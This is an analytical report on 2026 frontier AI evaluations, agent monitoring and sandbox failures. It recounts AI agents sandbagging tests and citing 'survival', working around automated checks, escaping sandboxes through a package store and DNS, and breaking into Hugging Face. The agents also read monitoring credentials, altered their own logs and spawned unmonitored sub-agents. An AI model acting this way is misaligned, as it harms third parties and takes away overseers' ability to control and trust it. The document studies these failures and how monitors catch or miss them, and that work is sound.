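Each test had what OpenAI calls a canary threshold. A model must meet all three to be High, so failing one test had been enough to keep earlier models below High. Meeting all three does not prove that a model is High, because the tests are easier than real attacks on well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex met all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

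OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it did not work consistently enough, and the evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was more consistent was weak. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the three-point gap between the models is about three attempts out of 102. Cyber Range showed a larger change. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, including one in which it had to discover for itself that a server was running a modified program, find a copy and work out how to attack it. Earlier models did this only when testers gave them key details.

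Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model solved 86% of Irregular's simulated network attacks but none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out an attack in many stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as a "conservative deployment posture". The mixed results fit that description better than a claim that the model could reliably attack hardened targets.

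The classification affected users. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a model with weaker cyber skills. A false alarm could therefore send a legitimate security researcher's requests to the weaker model, although OpenAI expected these measures to affect very little traffic.

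### Do the models help novices in a laboratory?

High scores on written tests don't show how much a model helps someone at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that studied this in 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

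The available models included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks of the trial, GPT-5. Their developers were treating both as models that might be able to give novices dangerous help, and the trial used them without safety classifiers. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

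The researchers had planned for far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than 2.5. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

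The intermediate results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

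The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform the abilities of an average novice. It doesn't prove that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to take precautions, since their thresholds refer to significant or meaningful help and experts have not agreed how much that is. Anthropic's planning trial measured something different, so its factor of 2.53 for a written plan does not directly conflict with this trial's 1.4 for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models. Newer models have since replaced them.

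### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

In cybersecurity, testers can let the model carry out the whole task itself. UK AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, so researchers can measure how far a run got even if it failed.

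Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished in 10 attempts.

This is stronger evidence of a dangerous ability than a score on a set of questions, because the model carried out a long attack. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, and that its ability against well-defended systems remained unknown.

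### What ten attempts can rule out

Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, but its true success rate may still be above zero. If a model finishes the attack with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 26%. A model that succeeds in roughly a quarter of its attempts would therefore fail all ten in about one of every 20 such tests.

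A tester would need 299 failures in a row to bring this upper limit on the success rate down to 1%. UK AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so 299 attempts could use about 30 billion tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%. Even the low end matters to a defender, because an attacker with a 7% chance on each attempt who could keep trying would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

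Comparing the two models on completed attacks alone is also difficult. If they were equally good, all three successes in their 20 combined attempts would still go to Claude Mythos Preview about one time in ten. It also completed more steps on average, 22 against 16, which adds to the evidence that it was better. UK AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed. A classification can therefore become out of date before the developer releases a model under a new name.

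Small numbers affect the developers' own tests too. In Cyber Range, OpenAI gives a model a pass on a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 56% of the time, so repeating the test could change the result. OpenAI also acknowledges in the ChatGPT agent card that its usual confidence intervals can be too narrow for very small sets of problems. These intervals reflect how much a model's results vary on the same problems, but not how much they might change with different problems.

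These calculations explain why developers write "cannot rule out". One success in a realistic test shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may come from bad luck, poor tools or too little time. As models approach a threshold, it becomes harder to show that they are still below it.

"Cannot rule out" covers everything from a remote possibility to near certainty. Developers could make decisions based on this phrase easier to judge by publishing the number of attempts and the highest success rate consistent with the results.

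### How tests mislead, and how developers respond

More attempts reduce the role of chance, but they don't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Some tests also become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from another, which researchers call saturation. On the virology questions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT agent, even the older GPT-4o beat the human average. Anthropic regarded its own virology questions as saturated because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded the experts' score.

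Developers respond by making tests harder. OpenAI replaced its capture-the-flag puzzles in 2025, and models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower on the new set. OpenAI had to retest its older models because their earlier scores were no longer comparable. UK AISI expects to need test networks with active defences, since undefended ones will soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models.

Contamination makes a score too high because the model has seen the answers or looked them up. OpenAI had reported that o3 with web access scored 43% on the questions about faulty laboratory procedures, just above the scientists' median of 42%. After OpenAI removed more contaminated results, o3's score fell below that median. OpenAI keeps some questions unpublished and runs some tests without web access. But turning off web access removes the ability that made ChatGPT agent more useful than o3 to SecureBio's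 testers, so a developer needs results with and without it.

A flaw in the test environment can also inflate a score. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex found a password in a logging system that OpenAI had exposed by mistake. It could then skip the part of the attack the scenario was meant to test. OpenAI fixed the flaw and reran the scenario, and the model solved it in the intended way.

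Weak elicitation can make a model score below its actual ability. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began answering some questions after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long search. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's. In Irregular's tests, a version of GPT-5.2 solved 100% of the network attacks and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86%, but the results are hard to compare because Irregular ran the two models with different software. In UK AISI's test, Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

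Developers try to reduce this problem with helpful-only models, better tools and longer runs. When GPT-5.3-Codex gave up on a challenge, Irregular told it to continue. OpenAI also counts a refusal as a correct answer when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. GPT-5.2 had responded to 30% of the questions on one biology test with a refusal or only a safe partial answer, which made it look less capable than it was.

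Counting refusals doesn't detect sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately answers wrongly, because the wrong answers look like ignorance. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo judged the overall rate of covert deception to be low but not zero.

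Precautionary classification adds some protection to the remedies for sandbagging in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, so deliberately poor answers would not have relaxed its safeguards there. In AI self-improvement, however, OpenAI ruled out High because the model's scores were too low, so deliberate underperformance could have changed the classification. Apollo did not report that the model had held back on those tests.

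## Spring to July 2026: monitoring moves from single actions to whole trajectories

The usual safety control for an AI agent checks one action at a time. Before the agent runs a command or sends a file, the surrounding software checks that action against a set of rules. It blocks forbidden actions, asks the user to approve sensitive ones, and allows the rest. This works reasonably well when an agent takes a dozen steps with its user watching. But a user can't constantly watch an agent that works for days, and a series of permitted actions can still do harm, as in the example of the shared drive.

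OpenAI had already tried reading longer records, though these came from chats. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Some faults appeared only over many messages. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and kept giving delivery times while the user waited for hours. GPT-5 was better than the older o3 at finding real faults without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1. This supports using the strongest available model as a monitor, as OpenAI did to monitor its own coding agents.

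### OpenAI's first monitor for coding agents

In spring 2026 OpenAI published its first account of how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models, reviewed everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought and tool calls. OpenAI reported that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. Serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

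The monitor found agents that disguised commands, used copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. Some also attempted prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a text in the hope that whoever processes it, usually another AI system, will obey them. In one session, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually replied with orders to ignore earlier instructions and delete security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt, which fits with the fact that the orders probably wouldn't have stopped the requests. But a program that obeyed them would still have lost the keys.

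OpenAI had found no sabotage, sandbagging or scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). Its agents mostly seemed to push too hard to finish the task, especially when the user's request accidentally encouraged them to work around a restriction.

The absence of sabotage in the records is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor can detect it. The monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported independently, plus others, but employees report only what they notice. OpenAI still had to test the monitor on agents trained to hide their reasoning. Another worry was that a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. OpenAI's researchers agreed that this risk needed watching and had several monitors, including older models, review each trajectory. They still preferred to rely mainly on the strongest model, partly because most of the misconduct they saw came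 from an excessive focus on completing the task.

This monitor already read whole trajectories, but a review within 30 minutes comes too late for some actions. An agent can publish a file or delete a folder in seconds.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI changed its approach because of a general-purpose model built to work by itself for very long periods. In May 2026, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. When a limited number of staff used the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but according to OpenAI, this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

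In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model being trained. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, and submitted its work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

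OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Leaking a training method for a small model is fairly harmless, but the leak was permanent, and a confidential file could have spread in the same way.

The two sets of instructions conflicted, so the model may have chosen GitHub because it misunderstood them, but that doesn't explain why it went on to break through a barrier. In another session, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. When an automatic check blocked the first attempt, the model worked around the check. It said so openly in its reasoning and in its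 comments to the user, so anyone who read the trajectory could have seen what it was doing.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like these.

### Why checks on single actions failed

Coding agents routinely submit code to GitHub. In the speedrun, doing so was wrong because it violated an instruction the model had received at the start, and a check of the submission alone cannot take that instruction into account. OpenAI also concluded that a model working over long periods can learn what an approval system misses and use those gaps to reach its goal.

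The problem is worse when a model keeps trying. If a barrier stops 99 of every 100 independent attempts, a model that makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A real model may do better, because it can learn from each failure. A check on single actions misses this repetition, even though a hundred attempts in a row are a clear warning.

An agent can also go wrong without meeting a barrier. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs. If a user sets a limit on Monday and the agent has lost track of it by Wednesday, a general list of forbidden actions won't include that limit, because it applied only to that task. A monitor has to compare the latest action with what the user asked for.

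### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began by turning the incidents into new tests, designed to resemble real use in content and length. It found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in practice. However, such tests are most useful for preventing repeats of past failures, and the existing tests had missed the speedrun submission. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and argues that developers should also begin with limited, monitored use that they can pause.

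The company then trained the model further to make it less likely to take unwanted actions without permission. Part of this training taught it to remember instructions for longer, and the resulting model stayed aligned through longer runs. Of the four changes, only this one acts directly on the model's propensity to misbehave, while the others help people find bad behaviour or limit its effects.

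The new trajectory monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a safety boundary or a limit set by the user, and it can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions easier to inspect in long sessions, which helps users judge whether a pause was justified.

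With the earlier coding monitor, serious cases went to human review. The new arrangement leaves the decision to the person who knows the task best, but that person also wants the task finished, and may be too quick to dismiss a warning after waiting two days for a result. Frequent false alarms would make this more likely. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the new safeguards cautious, and has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

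### The replay test

OpenAI tested the new system by recreating a small set of internal settings in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI did not publish the number of runs, a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

Those numbers matter because the model may not have repeated its earlier misconduct, since its behaviour varies by chance and OpenAI could not reconstruct the settings perfectly. If the model made 20 serious attempts and the monitor caught all of them, the monitor's true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The settings also came from failures OpenAI already knew about when it built the safeguards, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar failures.

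OpenAI gave three examples of the actions that the safeguards missed:

- The model started a second coding agent with looser permissions than the work required.
- After a resource disappeared, the model began exploring other machines that belonged to its user. It also tried, without success, to enter machines belonging to other employees, and had no good reason to do so.
- When its commands froze, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

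In the last two cases, something other than the monitor limited the damage. If the other employees' machines had been open, or the command had run a little faster, the same decisions by the model could have done more harm. Rating severity by what happened would therefore make the monitor look better than rating it by what the model tried to do. OpenAI doesn't say which it used.

After the test, OpenAI restored limited internal access. It reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The attack on Hugging Face that month began in an evaluation, not in ordinary internal use. The replay test was a reasonable basis for giving a few employees access that OpenAI could withdraw, but it would be weak evidence for a wider release.

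### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic monitor

Google DeepMind published its approach in June 2026. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, explain that the company plans for an untrusted agent much as a business plans for a rogue employee who already has access to the office. They measure a monitoring system by its coverage (the share of traffic it monitors), its recall (the share of misaligned behaviour it catches) and its time to response. The published figures for the three developers are uneven:

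| System | Coverage | Recall | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding monitor, spring 2026 | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | No rate published | Human review of serious cases within 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's trajectory monitor, July 2026 | No share published | No rate published | Can pause a session in progress |
| Anthropic's offline monitors, April 2026 | Most internal users; all reasoning output from the most common agent software, and samples of other use | 72% on one set of artificial examples; higher on some other tests | After the event; staff read about 50 trajectories a week |
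| Google DeepMind's prototype, June 2026 | A million coding tasks analysed; no share published | No rate published | After the event, with human review |

The agents that Google DeepMind's prototype flagged had often misunderstood the task or been too eager to complete it, as OpenAI also found. Most of the flagged events did not come from hostile intent. Shah and Flynn consider delayed review sufficient for low-risk, reversible actions, but want to block the most dangerous actions before they happen. Google DeepMind used its findings to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, another of Google's agents, to respond immediately to problems such as accidental data deletion. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that by July the company had built monitors into agents that its staff used and was still improving the monitors' quality and coverage.

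These monitors depend heavily on the agent's chain of thought. Shah and Farquhar argue that a model's written reasoning is often unreliable on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it, but that the model has to reason in writing to complete hard ones. A complicated plan to cause harm should therefore appear at least partly in text that a monitor can read. The argument applies less well to simple misconduct, and it would fail for a model that could do difficult reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind expects to rely more on the agent's behaviour, and possibly on its internal activity, if models learn to hide their reasoning.

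Anthropic has published more about its monitors' performance. It was already automatically monitoring its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, when it published its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). This monitoring is offline, meaning it examines records after the agent has acted. In April 2026 Anthropic described the system it was using for Claude Mythos Preview. One monitor read only what the agent wrote, including its chain of thought. Another also read the agent's input, so it could compare an action with the request behind it. This second monitor read everything the first had flagged, plus a random quarter of the exchanges in which agents used tools through the most common software. If those exchanges were chosen independently, it would read at least one in a series of ten about 94% of the time.

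These monitors flagged around 1% of internal traffic, far more than staff could read. A second stage therefore discarded 95% of the fuller monitor's flags and summarised the rest for researchers. When Anthropic planted five transcripts of misconduct in a day's traffic, this stage forwarded four. With only five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the share forwarded runs from about 28% to more than 99%.

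The system alerted researchers to several dangerous actions and to some dishonesty that nobody had noticed. It missed two accidents in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of jobs (tasks running on shared computers). The monitors flagged the exchanges, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to focus on routes to catastrophe. If most harmful actions come from eagerness or error, as Google DeepMind's data suggest, a filter designed mainly to detect sabotage will miss many of them.

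Anthropic still expects delayed monitoring to expose a seriously misaligned model, partly because such a model would probably act more than once. Its calculation only partly supports this. Suppose a model has many opportunities to do harm and independently takes each with the same probability. The chance of exactly one harmful act is then at most about 37%, so, as Anthropic points out, the model would probably act either never or at least twice. But at the probability that produces this maximum, the chance of no acts is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. A model that acts at all would therefore act only once in about 58% of cases. Repeated acts become more likely if the probability is higher and less likely if it is lower. Anthropic presents offline monitoring as a defence against threats from which it can recover, which excludes a single irreversible act.

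Monitoring can also miss an agent because it never receives the agent's records. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident from the company's report of the same name. Outdated instructions led an agent to start sub-agents that ran without monitoring or the normal permission checks. Anthropic discovered the sub-agents because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes that this sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

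The same report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) doubted that the company would notice serious misconduct. Anthropic's models had gained unintended internet access during evaluations and broken into real websites, and the company found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Those evaluations ran in an outside company's environment, so the failure is stronger evidence of a gap in monitoring coverage than of errors by the monitors. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It identified evaluations, especially those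 run by third parties, as the gap in its earlier work. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

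## July to November 2026: isolation fails and is rebuilt

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its reassuring account of the new trajectory safeguards, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet. On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the incident, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's investigation, carried out with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined what the agents did and why.

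### A test with the safeguards switched off

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with its safeguards on, played a smaller part. With the usual safeguards off, OpenAI relied mainly on isolation to prevent harm.

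OpenAI gave each run its own container, a common kind of sandbox, and controlled the network separately. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal package store. Many runs used the same login. The store was meant to reduce contact with the internet by fetching packages on the agents' behalf, but because it had that access, an agent that found a flaw in the store could use it to reach the internet.

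According to METR, the store also did not hide one user's activity from another, so agents noticed that others were working in parallel and began leaving them messages. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others.

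The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live systems. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. To do this, they used flaws in Hugging Face's software and login details that other people had accidentally exposed online. They stored material in an account at another company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

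Agents attacked OpenAI's research systems too. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. That day agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the system meant to detect it, which is one reason to keep a monitoring system separate from the computers it monitors.

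### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to pass their test by cheating, but they give different motives for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

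METR's explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents had a way to produce the answers before the attack began. Keeping the solutions off the internet would have removed the motive OpenAI describes, but not the one METR describes. METR understood that the scorer did not in fact check how agents had obtained their answers. If so, the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

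METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. There was so much text that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could redact non-public information, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. The review did not cover earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth an estimated $400,000.

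Both accounts suggest that impossible tasks were a trigger. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board when they had more time to work.

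Training had made this behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed a training run used to produce the main model in the attack and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during the run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

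OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. None of these was rare on its own, however. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot easily ensure every task in a large training run is solvable, and agents had been leaving each other notes since May. Similar failures were therefore likely unless OpenAI changed the models or their environment.

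The agents also tried to alter the records of their own work. Trajectory monitoring needs a log that the agent cannot change. METR found that the agents had succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the cases it saw were small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may refer to different copies of the records.

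### Two months of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. On 8 May, an agent in training could not reach files it needed from the internet, so it tried to get them by attacking the package store, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the store to get online, and an internal team had seen one of them using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

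On 27 June, a security tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy agent activity made the package store unavailable. While restoring it, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a flaw OpenAI had not known about.

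According to OpenAI, incident response leaders did not realise at the time how significant the communication between agents was. Staff had treated the events of early July as a compromised service, and repaired the service without addressing why the agents kept attacking it.

OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour might have made that reason clearer, but OpenAI was not running them on these trajectories. It had concentrated them on its staff's coding agents and its main training runs. Its security tools could detect unusual network activity but not an agent's stated plan to cheat. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

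### Breaches at other developers

Other disclosures soon followed. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. During a test in July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a real website, read information and changed a database. In August, UK AISI reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken 19 unauthorised actions online across ten rounds of testing. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also lists Google among the companies whose AI has reportedly misbehaved.

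These cases are less alike than the headlines suggest. In some, a model defeated barriers that were supposed to hold. In others, somebody had set up the barriers wrongly, or the tester had deliberately given the model access to the web. The clearest examples are these:

| Case | State of the isolation | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May | Deliberately open: OpenAI allowed web access through a controlled service | Used other people's exposed credentials to create content on Hugging Face |
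| OpenAI's ExploitGym test, July | Defeated through previously unknown software flaws | Broke into Hugging Face and attacked OpenAI's research systems |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, found after July's breach | Misconfigured: the models had internet access that nobody had intended | Entered real outside systems in three cases |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Misconfigured: a supporting service passed requests to the outside | Sent questions to a public chatbot |

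The agents in the July breach had the skill to get through the existing barriers, so a developer can respond by building stronger ones. Stronger barriers would have helped less in Anthropic's cases, where checking the connection before the test might have been enough. If a developer deliberately allows web access, harm depends mainly on what the model tends to do and how quickly somebody notices.

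The unauthorised actions in UK AISI's tests are mainly evidence about propensity. There were nineteen in ten rounds, but the total does not show whether they were spread across most rounds or concentrated in a few. Neither figure measures how well a sandbox would have held.

Anthropic said in its post of 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet in October, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy.

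### How OpenAI rebuilt the barriers

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training of the latest models intended for release. When the post appeared on 18 August, the company's largest planned RL run and much of the work with Astra, the model it would soon classify as Critical in cybersecurity, were still on hold.

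The new design starts from the assumption that an agent will sometimes break through a barrier. Instead of relying on one strong wall, OpenAI tried to make sure that a single break would not open the internet or another internal network. The main changes were:

| Part of the system | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | A container for each run | A small virtual machine for high-risk or untrusted code |
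| Network | Rules that varied by type of work, with routes through supporting services | Two separate barriers, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster; a short list of approved destinations |
| Shared services | Many runs used the same package store and login | OpenAI removed the store from this environment and isolated, restricted or replaced other services |
| Privileges | Credentials that gave access to more than a task required | Fewer standing privileges, meaning permissions that a program holds even when it does not need them |
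| Checking | Tests of individual systems and controls | Repeated attacks on the whole environment, carried out partly by OpenAI's own models |

Programs in a container usually share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw in that core can let a program escape onto the host. A virtual machine is harder to escape because it runs its own operating system on simulated hardware, so an agent must also find a flaw in the simulation. OpenAI then placed network controls outside the virtual machine, where an agent that takes over the machine should not be able to change them.

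Separate barriers matter when there are many agents. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of getting through a barrier. With 1,200 agents and one barrier, at least one agent will almost certainly get through. With two barriers that fail independently, each agent's chance of getting through both is one in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of the 1,200 succeeds is about 11%.

That is a large improvement, but 11% is still high for an event that could lead to another attack. The real figure could be much higher, because the agents in July shared what they learned, so one agent's success could give hundreds of others a working method. Both barriers could also fail together if they depend on the same login system or contain the same mistake. Removing shared services and logins therefore makes the remaining barriers more independent, as well as closing particular routes.

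### The failure of 20 September

OpenAI had by then built what it calls an offline world for its frontier models, an environment with stored copies of web pages and no live internet connection. On 20 September, an unreleased research model reached the internet from inside it. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the model's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried and failed to contact search engines directly. It then found that the environment's domain name system (DNS), which looks up the addresses of websites, was passing requests to the outside, and used this gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

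The damage was far smaller than in July, but the causes were similar. An agent could not complete its task with the tools it had, so it looked for others. As in July, it got out through a supporting service that OpenAI had not fully closed. The agent used the gap harmlessly, but the gap still mattered because a channel that lets a model send questions can also carry other information out. OpenAI's monitors detected the behaviour, but the automatic stop failed and a person had to cancel the run about two and a half hours later.

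OpenAI paused its frontier training for 11 days. It closed the gap at two independent layers and limited DNS requests to approved names and types. It decided not to continue training the model involved. RL training and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October.

The September incident shows the limits of designing barriers to stop the most capable attackers. The agents in July had used previously unknown flaws, but this model needed only a wrong setting. Any change to a system can introduce one, even if the system is well designed. OpenAI had warned in its August report that small, unrelated changes could combine to open a gap, and that one round of checks would not be enough.

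### How training works without the internet

On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* set out the new policy of training frontier models and running most evaluations without live internet access. The company noted that models in these settings may not have finished their safety training and that it deliberately tests them under difficult conditions.

Models that customers will use to browse the web need to practise first, so OpenAI has collected and indexed a large number of web pages for training. An agent searches this index and opens stored copies of the pages. It also has a browser, tools for operating a computer and environments for writing code. It can practise choosing search terms, comparing pages and using software, but nothing it does reaches a real website. It may communicate only with other agents that have permission (Engadget).

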